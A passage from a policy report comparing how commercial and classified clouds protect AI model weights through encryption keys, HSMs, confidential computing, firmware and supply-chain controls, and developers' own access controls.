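| Dedicated HSM in the cloud | The same accounts, through an HSM that the customer runs | The customer has to restore its own HSMs |
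| Keys outside the cloud | The same accounts, if the customer's outside system answers | The customer has to restore that system and its connection to the cloud |

By default, the cloud provider manages the keys; the other three arrangements are optional. Under that default, anyone with permission to read the file can usually get it decrypted. Customer-managed keys add a second permission, which a developer can have a different administrator control. A dishonest storage administrator would then need help from whoever controls the key.

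AWS's *Key stores* compares the company's options for storing keys. Customers can let AWS generate the master key or import their own. They can set an imported key to expire or delete it immediately. AWS commits to 99.999% availability for both kinds of key, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It doesn't commit to this for a dedicated HSM or an external key.

Customers have the most control when their keys are held outside the cloud. AWS's external key store, launched in 2022, forwards each request to use a key to a hardware security module (HSM) that the customer runs, and AWS says the key never leaves that device. AWS (2022) lists Thales, Entrust and Fortanix among the companies that helped shape the design. Google's External Key Manager works similarly, and Google can attach a reason to each request so that the customer can decide whether to refuse it. Microsoft sells a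 single-customer HSM service, and in 2025 it announced external keys for Azure as part of its plans for European customers.

AWS recommends its external key store only to customers who have a requirement they cannot change to keep keys outside AWS. It says all its key stores are equally secure and argues that, for most customers, the risk of delays and outages outweighs the perceived security benefit of the external one.

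The argument about outages is sound. If the external key system failed, a model already in accelerator memory would keep running, but a server that restarted couldn't load it. A training job that crashed couldn't read its last checkpoint, and thousands of expensive chips might sit idle. AWS also warns that external keys are too slow for heavy storage traffic, but this matters less for weights, because a 12-terabyte checkpoint stored in five-gigabyte pieces needs only about 2,400 data keys.

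The claim of equal security is weaker, because it depends on AWS's own systems being sound. An external key gives the developer a log that AWS can't alter and a way to cut off future access without AWS's help. It would also make it harder for an intruder inside AWS or a court to obtain stored weights without the developer's knowledge. But the data key still goes back to AWS, which uses it to decrypt the file. And if a thief takes over an authorised account, the external key system will probably approve the thief's requests unless it has additional checks, such as a limit on how many pieces of a checkpoint anyone can open in a day.

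A developer can go further by encrypting the weights before uploading them, so that the storage service never has a usable key. The machines that run the model still need a key to decrypt the weights.

### What HSM validation covers

The FIPS 140-3 standard for encryption devices and software has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but little physical protection, and Level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence. A Level 3 device must also resist tampering, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. Level 4 adds stronger defences against physical attack and against abnormal temperatures or voltages.

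AWS's documentation lists the HSMs that protect every master key in its standard key service as Level 3, so customers get Level 3 by default. Google and Microsoft also offer Level 3 HSMs, but they sell cheaper software-protected keys as well, so customers may have to choose HSM protection to get Level 3. Some HSMs may still be certified under the older FIPS 140-2, which NIST was due to retire in September 2026.

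Validation of a hardware security module (HSM) shows that a laboratory tested the device. It doesn't cover the policy that controls who may use the keys, or the services that receive data keys from the HSM. A better HSM would therefore do little to stop a thief who has an authorised account.

### How a stolen signing key opened Microsoft's email

Clouds also depend on signing keys, which are used to prove identity. When someone signs in, the cloud issues an access token, a digital pass that accompanies each later request. The cloud signs the token with its key, and its other services accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for any account it covers, without a password.

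In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen signing key to read email hosted by Microsoft. The fullest public account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US government panel of officials and private experts.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a large outage linked to the process. No alarm warned staff that the old key still worked.

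The key should have opened only consumer email. Microsoft had set up a common service that listed both its consumer and business keys, but hadn't properly updated the software that was supposed to distinguish between them. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

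The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The Department had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens.

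Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a failed program's memory), which the group could have reached through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

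The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Part of its evidence came from Microsoft's competitors, which already had defences that Microsoft lacked:

- Google recorded as many tokens as possible when it issued them, so that a forged token would match no record. It also replaced keys automatically where it could.
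- AWS gave each customer's users separate keys, and derived narrower signing keys from them. Each signature authorised only one specific action.
- Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys for signing requests.

The Board recommended that all providers replace signing keys automatically and often, store them in isolated systems such as HSMs, and limit each key's reach, for example to one customer. It also wanted providers to log all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, and give customers those logs free for at least six months.

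In June and July 2023 Microsoft revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It later stopped charging extra for the detailed mail logs. In November 2023 it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. He had served on the Board, so his view carries some weight, but he gave few details. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it now generates and stores these signing keys in HSMs and replaces them automatically, in its public and US government clouds. This would fix the main weakness the Board found in how Microsoft managed keys, though the evidence is Microsoft's own report.

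The group stole email, and there is no public evidence that it took any model weights. But the same method could work against weights if a thief could use a stolen signing key to forge tokens for the cloud's storage and key services. Customer-managed encryption keys wouldn't prevent this, because the services would treat the thief as an authorised user and decrypt the file. Encrypting the weights before upload would help if the thief couldn't also use a forged token to reach a machine that holds the encryption key.

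### Keys and credentials in classified regions

An air-gapped region can't send requests to a commercial key service, so it needs its own HSMs, master keys and signing keys. A signing key stolen from the commercial cloud shouldn't work in the classified one, and the thief would have no connection over which to try it. An unclassified government region also has its own sign-in system, but it is reachable from the internet. The State Department's licence, which Microsoft designed for government agencies, gave the Department better logs but didn't block the forged tokens.

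Classified regions also rely on government-issued credentials. DISA's guide covers providers' use of the Defense Department's public-key infrastructure, the system that issues digital certificates to people and machines. A certificate links a person to a key, typically carried on a smart card or similar device. A provider can't issue valid certificates, so breaking into its staff directory wouldn't be enough to create a new government user.

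This protection may cover only sign-in. If the cloud checks the certificate once and then issues its own access token, a thief with the cloud's signing key could forge the token and skip the certificate. How the hyperscalers' classified regions handle this isn't public.

The NSA also sets the algorithms for national security systems. Its current list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, requires 256-bit keys for AES, the usual method of encrypting stored files. Commercial clouds already use AES with keys of that length, so a weight file on disk gets much the same encryption in commercial and government clouds. The larger difference is in key exchange and digital signatures, for which the NSA requires newer algorithms.

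### The switch to post-quantum algorithms

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key algorithms, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, use a pair of keys, one public and one private. They let two computers agree on a secret over an open network and let a computer check a signature without being able to forge one. A large quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms widely used today. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the replacements as algorithms designed to be secure against quantum computers.

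The White House's June memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), had already told federal agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The previous target was 2035.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA asked organisations to list their public-key algorithms, update the systems that issue certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January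 2027. The NSA and two other US bodies said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Tsai quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that he had been briefed and advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs to move. His advice doesn't confirm that either algorithm is broken.

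Quantum computers probably put model weights at risk more through sign-in and software updates than through stored files. The NSA's instructions concentrate on public-key algorithms, and AES with 256-bit keys should hold up well even against a quantum computer. An attacker who can break a signature algorithm could forge access tokens without the stolen key that Storm-0558 used, and might also forge the signature on a software update.

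Attackers can also record encrypted traffic now to decrypt later, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing so. This is a smaller danger for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model loses much of its value within several years. The theft would still matter if the model had dangerous abilities.

The security of the new algorithms is also somewhat uncertain. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Otto reported that the company saw no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Data centres therefore need to be able to replace algorithms more than once. Some hardware can't support this. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the agency's warning that some equipment bought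 today may be impossible to secure later. Chips that check their start-up software with a permanently built-in algorithm are a likely example.

Commercial clouds are partway through the move to post-quantum cryptography. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed cloud services among the products that use the new standards or are moving to them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which gave no completion date. Google's target is 2029. An AI developer that finishes its own transition in 2027 could therefore still depend on older algorithms in its provider's cloud.

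Customers who keep tighter control of their keys may also have to wait for post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA. AWS's standard key service supports ML-DSA signing keys, but not if the customer imports the key. Its dedicated and external key stores support only symmetric encryption keys, so they can't hold any signing keys.

### A running model needs readable weights

Encryption can protect weights on a disk or a cable, but they must be decrypted before an accelerator can compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

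Usually, the storage service decrypts the file before sending it to a server, so readable weights can sit in ordinary memory as well as in the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. They note that the data is still unencrypted during computation, so they also call for tamper protection around the chip's cores and memory.

The key service checks a request only when a server loads the model. The server may then run for weeks with the weights in memory, and revoking the key wouldn't remove them. Serving systems restart and expand automatically, at any hour, so a person can't realistically approve each load. The developer has to give the servers standing permission to decrypt the weights, and an intruder who controls one of those servers inherits that permission. A stricter policy can restrict keys to chips that prove what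 software they are running, but those chips still hold the decrypted weights in memory.

### Verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored files with provider-managed keys | Standard | All three hyperscalers |
| Master keys in Level 3 HSMs | Standard at AWS; optional at Google and Microsoft | AWS documents FIPS 140-3 |
| Customer-managed keys | Optional | All three |
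| Dedicated HSM | Optional | AWS CloudHSM and Azure Managed HSM, for example |
| Keys held outside the cloud | Optional | AWS and Google; Microsoft has announced a version |
| Encrypting weights before upload | Optional | The customer does it |
| Automatic replacement of the provider's signing keys | Standard at Google and Microsoft | Google where possible; Microsoft since the 2023 intrusion |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Optional for some services | Commercial clouds are still moving; national security purchases must comply from January 2027 |
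| Air-gapped key hierarchy | Government-only in hyperscalers' regions | Classified regions; Google's air-gapped product can offer one on private premises |
| Government-issued certificates for sign-in | Government-only | Defense Department and classified systems |
| Compulsory NSA algorithm list | Government-only | National security systems; anyone may use the algorithms |

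## Are the weights protected while the model runs, and can the hardware be trusted?

Weights must be readable while the model runs, so anyone who controls the server's operating system, or the hypervisor beneath it, may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to prevent this. The chips set aside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and the developer withholds the decryption key until it has proof that the area is genuine. This works only if the hardware is sound, which depends partly on its firmware and supply chain.

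### From start-up to a running model

On a server with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the process runs roughly as follows. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* provides the outline, and Nvidia's description of its container software provides details of the key release.

1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. The key never leaves the chip.
2. When the server starts, the GPU and the main processor (the CPU) measure the firmware and software they load. A measurement works like a checksum, so any change to the software changes it.
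3. The chips sign their measurements. This signed proof is called an attestation.
4. A verifier, such as Nvidia's online attestation service, compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
5. If they match, a key broker (a service that controls the decryption key) sends the key into the protected area. The weights stay encrypted until then.
6. Software inside the protected area decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. If the model needs several GPUs, they also encrypt what they send each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips.

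An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should then see only encrypted data. This gives more protection than a customer-managed key, because a thief can't use a stolen account alone to decrypt the weights on a machine they choose.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory, the measurements will still match. The developer's staff also decide which software to approve, so someone who controlled that decision could approve a version that copies the weights out. The check normally happens only at start-up, so it wouldn't detect an intruder who broke into the program later.

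RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that developers should adopt confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer from about the start of 2026. For SL4, RAND asks for three things:

- The protected area must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the protected area and never leave it.
- Only audited, signed code may run there, and it may output nothing except the model's answers.

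Current products don't meet the physical requirement. The usual key broker sends in a key from outside, so it also seems to fail the requirement on keys if that requirement is read literally. The developer could meet the requirement on code, but would have to audit everything that runs beside the weights.

### Which accelerators support it

Nvidia is well ahead of the other chipmakers. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute*, a list of the company's posts, dates early access to confidential computing on the H100 to July 2023 and general access to April 2024.

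| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | Yes | Doesn't support large-scale training |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, with encrypted links | Up to eight GPUs in the B200 and B300 servers |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | One rack |
| AMD Instinct | No; the CPU extends its own protection to the GPU | Depends on the CPU and the link |
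| Google TPU | None documented by early 2026 | Has secure start-up and a root of trust |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | None documented by early 2026 | Relies on Nitro's isolation of the server |

The H100 controls access to its own memory but doesn't encrypt it. According to elsiejang1, it also leaves some data about commands readable, and the timing of memory transfers could reveal information.

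The eight-GPU limit mattered less for serving than for training, because a trillion-parameter model can fit in one server. Nvidia is now extending protection to larger groups of GPUs. VentureBeat described the Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, as the first to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them as one system. In October Nvidia extended confidential computing support to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Large training runs still spread over many racks, so the developer has to protect the traffic between racks separately.

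The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a developer a whole server without the provider's hypervisor. The developer runs and verifies the software, which NVIDIA says keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Google is adding support to its A4X Max machines, and Sina lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form. Customers get confidential computing only if they choose a machine and a configuration that use it.

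The evidence on Google's and Amazon's own chips is older. A Google representative told elsiejang1 in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing on the accelerator, and that Google might add it to the roadmap if customer demand grew. A month later Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs in what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. These seem to rely on locked-down servers rather than memory encryption inside the TPU, but they provide some of the missing protection.

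Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas that even the customer's own administrators can't enter. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcribed talk, they have no outside network connection and support attestation. But they have traditionally run only on the CPU, so they could protect a key but not a model running on Trainium.

Differences in protection between chips matter for developers who use several kinds, such as Anthropic, which trains and serves models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. Such a developer can restrict its most sensitive model to protected chips, but then it can't use much of its computing capacity for that model. Otherwise, a thief can target the copy on the least protected chip.

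### What it costs, and who uses it at scale

Nvidia measured how much confidential computing reduces performance on a B300 server running Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. It compared the same virtual machine with confidential computing on and off, at seven loads from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Length of prompt and answer | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% |
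| 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen results were that good. The average loss was about 4%, which on a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would be like losing 4,000 of them. That is expensive, but probably tolerable for a developer that takes theft by a state seriously.

The performance loss comes mostly from the encryption needed each time the CPU hands the GPU a piece of work, so sending many small pieces slows the work more than sending a few large ones. Nvidia says it also measured the delay before the first token of an answer, but doesn't include it in its table of results. The test didn't cover training or a model spread over a whole rack. An independent test of those cases would be more useful to a frontier developer than another benchmark on one server.

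The closest known example of a large frontier service is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. In June 2026 Apple began expanding it from its own data centres to Google Cloud, using Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. NVIDIA says Apple and Google custom-built the models with technology behind Gemini. Google Cloud (2026) says the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency.

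Apple's main purpose is to keep users' requests private. The same isolation should make it harder for cloud staff to copy the weights, but neither Nvidia nor Google claims that the system fully prevents weight theft. No leading developer has publicly confirmed that its main chatbot or programming interface runs entirely on confidential accelerators, although Apple's service shows that the technology can work for a mass-market product.

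### Attacks that vendors exclude

Vendors design these products to resist malicious software and administrators, but their threat models exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues note. They add that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected area to isolate its memory and verify code, so NVIDIA's April 2025 release required an AMD or Intel processor with its own confidential computing. A weakness in the CPU can therefore undermine the GPU's protection even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

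In autumn 2025 academics published three physical attacks on those CPUs. Each used a small device, placed between a memory module and its socket, to observe or redirect encrypted data on its way to the processor. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham among others, used a device that cost about $50. WireTap and TEE.fail, led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on current DDR5 machines. The attackers had to open the server and control its operating system.

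TEE.fail matters most for AI. The researchers extracted keys that Intel processors use for attestation, and could then forge evidence that an unprotected machine was protected. They showed that this could also defeat the checks on a server with confidential Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their products, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical controls reduce the risk.

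The vendors' answer is reasonable for a locked hall with cameras, where a stranger would struggle to open a server unnoticed. It is less convincing if the attacker is a technician who works on the servers every day. RAND's lowest class of attacker could afford the equipment but would need much more skill to use it.

An attacker could also forge attestations from outside the data centre by buying a server of the right model, extracting its attestation key in private and signing false evidence with it. If the key broker accepted any genuine Intel processor, it might send the decryption key to the attacker's machine. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the broker. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting only a list of processors known to be in its provider's racks, but someone then has to keep the list accurate as staff replace failed servers.

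Some attacks don't require physical access. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a GPU's memory isn't properly cleared, it may expose one customer's data to the next, which could include fragments of a model. They also cite research on Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. On a GPU, Rowhammer can badly reduce a model's accuracy, so it is more useful there for sabotage than for theft.

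### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for sending weights to machines that the developer doesn't run. It lets the developer set the conditions for decryption, such as the chip type and approved software. The standard addresses a growing problem, since some customers want a frontier model on their own premises or in a national cloud, where the developer has no technical means of enforcing its contract.

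*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a protected program obtains its key. The program first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, then produce an attestation tied to that challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, including whether any have been revoked. If everything matches, it encrypts the key so that only that program can decrypt it; otherwise, it withholds the key.

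The developer can also withdraw access later, but weights already in memory would presumably stay there unless the software checked its access again and shut itself down.

The public demonstration shows much less than the standard describes. It runs the broker and the protected program together in an ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests all use synthetic certificates, and none checks the cryptography on a GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential-computing servers in Azure and Google Cloud. That is better evidence, though it comes from the company that wrote the standard.

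The standard also can't distinguish an attestation key inside a chip from one an attacker has extracted, because both produce valid signatures. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Firmware and the management plane

A server contains a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart and repair the server remotely. The controller runs independently of the main operating system and, according to Guo and Tomlinson, can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. They list known weaknesses, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that give an outsider full remote control. An attacker who takes over a controller may be able to move into the server.

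Confidential computing should prevent a compromised controller from reading protected memory directly. The controller could still switch the server off, or try to load altered firmware and wait for the next restart. Three defences make this harder:

- A hardware root of trust is a component that checks the first software a machine loads, using a key or code that an attacker can't change remotely. Google builds its own, called Titan. On AWS servers, a Nitro chip guards the motherboard's firmware and prevents the main processor from altering it.
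- Signed firmware lets the hardware reject any version that the manufacturer hasn't approved. It offers no protection if a thief has the signing key. It may also allow an old, approved version with a known flaw, unless the hardware blocks downgrades.
- An isolated management network keeps the controllers away from customers' traffic and the internet, so an intruder in a rented machine has no route to them.

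Roots of trust and signed firmware are standard across the hyperscalers' modern servers. The hyperscalers say less about how they isolate their commercial management networks, which are not subject to a closed-enclave requirement like IL6's.

Bare-metal servers have no hypervisor between the customer and the hardware, so a malicious customer may be able to reach the firmware and leave malicious code there for the next customer. Guo and Tomlinson list bare-metal rental among the ways that attacks on start-up firmware become feasible. A developer that uses Confidential Bare Metal to exclude the provider therefore still depends on the provider to clean each server between customers, although attestation should reveal changes to any firmware that it measures.

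An AI server also has separate firmware in its accelerators, network cards and storage controllers, usually from several companies. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends vetting the suppliers of this firmware and matching update practices to the sensitivity of the site. It adds that buyers have little bargaining power because so few companies make the key AI hardware. A hyperscaler ordering hundreds of thousands of chips can probably demand a security review, but a small AI cloud waiting for its allocation of GPUs probably can't.

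### Where the hardware comes from

Attestation proves that a chip holds a genuine key, but if someone altered the design before the factory installed the key, the tampered chip would still have valid credentials. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Guo and Tomlinson add that demand for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

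Hyperscalers reduce the risk by designing more of the equipment themselves. Google designs its own server boards and vets the companies that supply the parts. Amazon designs its Nitro and Trainium chips, and Microsoft designs some of its own processors and accelerators. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that outsiders can inspect. Designing a chip gives a company more control over what should be in it, but outside factories still make these chips, so the company has to check that the finished chips match its design.

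Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that each chip blocks the host from protected memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. They also recommend inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests.

Sampling is much better at detecting a faulty batch than a targeted attack. If someone tampered with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. Even then, the tests would miss a backdoor that stayed dormant while they ran.

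Government rules mainly restrict who may supply equipment. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also generally bars agencies from contracting with companies that use this equipment as an important part of their own systems, so it affects the hyperscalers' commercial regions as well. From December 2027, another law will restrict federal purchases of products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers. These rules remove some obvious risks, but equipment from a permitted supplier may still have been tampered with.

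The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme goes further by accrediting the factories and other companies that make chips for sensitive government systems. Thiergart and colleagues say private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government, and suggest that it could help with some components. It is unlikely to help much with accelerators, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in its commercial factories in Taiwan. A government that wants competitive performance from its AI cloud has to buy much the same chips as everyone else.

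### Do classified regions offer the same protection?

None of the three hyperscalers has said publicly whether customers in its classified regions can use confidential computing on accelerators. The chips probably have the feature, since government regions use commercial hardware. Switching it on takes more work behind an air gap, because a server there can't contact Nvidia's online attestation service. The region would need its own verifier, and staff would have to bring in updated lists of good measurements and revoked certificates. If those lists were months old, the verifier might approve firmware with a known flaw.

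Google's portable air-gapped cloud is the best public lead on whether classified installations protect weights while a model runs. In 2025 Google and Nvidia announced that Gemini would run on it, using Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. Google has a strong reason to want this protection, because it has little control over Gemini's weights behind a customer's air gap. But the announcement doesn't show that any Secret or Top Secret installation uses confidential computing.

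Commercial clouds therefore appear to be ahead on protecting weights in use. They get new chips and software sooner, and a developer can check much of the protection for itself. Classified regions are stronger against physical attacks, which chip vendors exclude from their threat models. Guards, cleared technicians and searches at the door make it much harder to fit a device to a server's memory. The two kinds of protection complement each other, and a developer worried about state attackers would want both. A developer choosing only one may do better in a commercial region with confidential GPUs if the greater threat is the provider's remote administrators, but should do better in a classified region if it is someone who can touch the servers.

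Auditors can't yet help much with the comparison. As elsiejang1 points out, NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first confidential GPUs shipped, and the guidance doesn't cover accelerators.

### Verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on Nvidia accelerators | Optional | Google Cloud, Azure and some smaller clouds; no hyperscaler has confirmed it in classified regions |
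| Memory encryption on Google's and Amazon's own accelerators | In neither | Based on public documentation up to early 2026 |
| Key release only after attestation | Optional | The customer sets the conditions |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Optional | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin in confidential mode |
| Accelerators that resist physical attack while running | In neither | Vendors exclude it from their threat models |
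| Hardware root of trust and signed firmware | Standard | All three hyperscalers |
| Management plane inside a closed enclave | Government-only | Required at IL6 |
| Provider-designed boards or security chips | Standard | All three hyperscalers, to differing extents |
| Exclusion of named Chinese equipment makers | Standard | Companies with federal contracts, including the hyperscalers |
| Chips from accredited trusted foundries | Government-only | Some government components; probably not leading accelerators |
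| Sample testing of accelerators' security features | In neither | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues; hyperscalers may do it unannounced |

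## What do AI developers add to the cloud's own security?

A protected chip runs whatever software the developer has approved, and a storage service gives a checkpoint to any account the developer has authorised. The cloud company doesn't make those decisions, so one developer's weights can be poorly protected in a data centre that holds another's safely.

### Who secures what

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. AWS, for example, secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers, while the customer secures the data and software it puts there. An AI developer therefore decides who may read its weights, which code may process them and where copies may go. It also has to protect its employees' laptops and accounts, which are often the easiest way in.

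The division depends on who owns the site and who runs the model:

| Hosting | Building and guards | Firmware and host software | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Rented from a hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Developer |
| Rented from a smaller AI cloud | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company, or partly the developer on bare-metal servers | Developer |
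| Hyperscaler's model service | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Mostly the hyperscaler |

A developer that runs its own data centre doesn't have to trust a cloud provider's administrators. It can also install equipment that AWS wouldn't accept from a customer, such as a physical bandwidth limiter. But it has to provide the guards, firmware checks and key-storage devices itself, and a company new to running data centres may do this worse than a hyperscaler.

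Security varies more among smaller clouds. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these, runs customers' work on bare-metal servers and uses separate Nvidia network processors to keep customers apart, much as AWS uses Nitro. A developer can't assume that every small provider does the same. In August 2026 Anthropic named the uneven security of its computing providers as one reason why protecting weights is getting harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document.

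Anthropic sells its main models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. According to AWS's documentation, Bedrock staff copy each developer's model into AWS-run accounts that the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but the developer's rules for its own staff don't govern that copy, so it has to rely on its contract and the hyperscaler's controls.

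### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic publishes the more detailed list. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic described ten controls on the weights of its more capable models. Six of them restrict who can get in and from where:

- A second employee must approve each request for access to weights.
- Employees sign in with hardware security keys.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems that contain weights.
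- Employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- Cloud accounts with high privileges must sign in again every hour.
- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations.

The last of these could help against forged access tokens like the ones Storm-0558 used on Microsoft's email, because a thief with a token that the system accepts would also need to get inside an approved network. The other four controls limit outbound bandwidth, stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, separate networks by sensitivity, and gather logs in one place for automated alarms.

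In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let each team return only after it had met specified criteria. Most teams had met them by early summer.

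The *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May, is OpenAI's current public account of how it protects model weights (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and uses multi-factor sign-in, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. It also says it regularly reviews who has access, screens employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity. It runs red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and has outside SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits.

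These measures are sensible, but OpenAI describes them too generally for a close comparison with Anthropic's. It gives multi-party approval as an example of an access control but doesn't specify which requests need it. The statement would be true whether two people had to approve every download of a checkpoint or only the creation of new administrators.

AI companies are also recruiting people who know how foreign intelligence agencies work. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had hired from the CIA.

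### What the other four committed to in 2025

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all set out commitments in 2025, but may have changed them since.

Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's scale. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does much less good if its rivals don't match it. The recommendations therefore don't show which level Google had reached.

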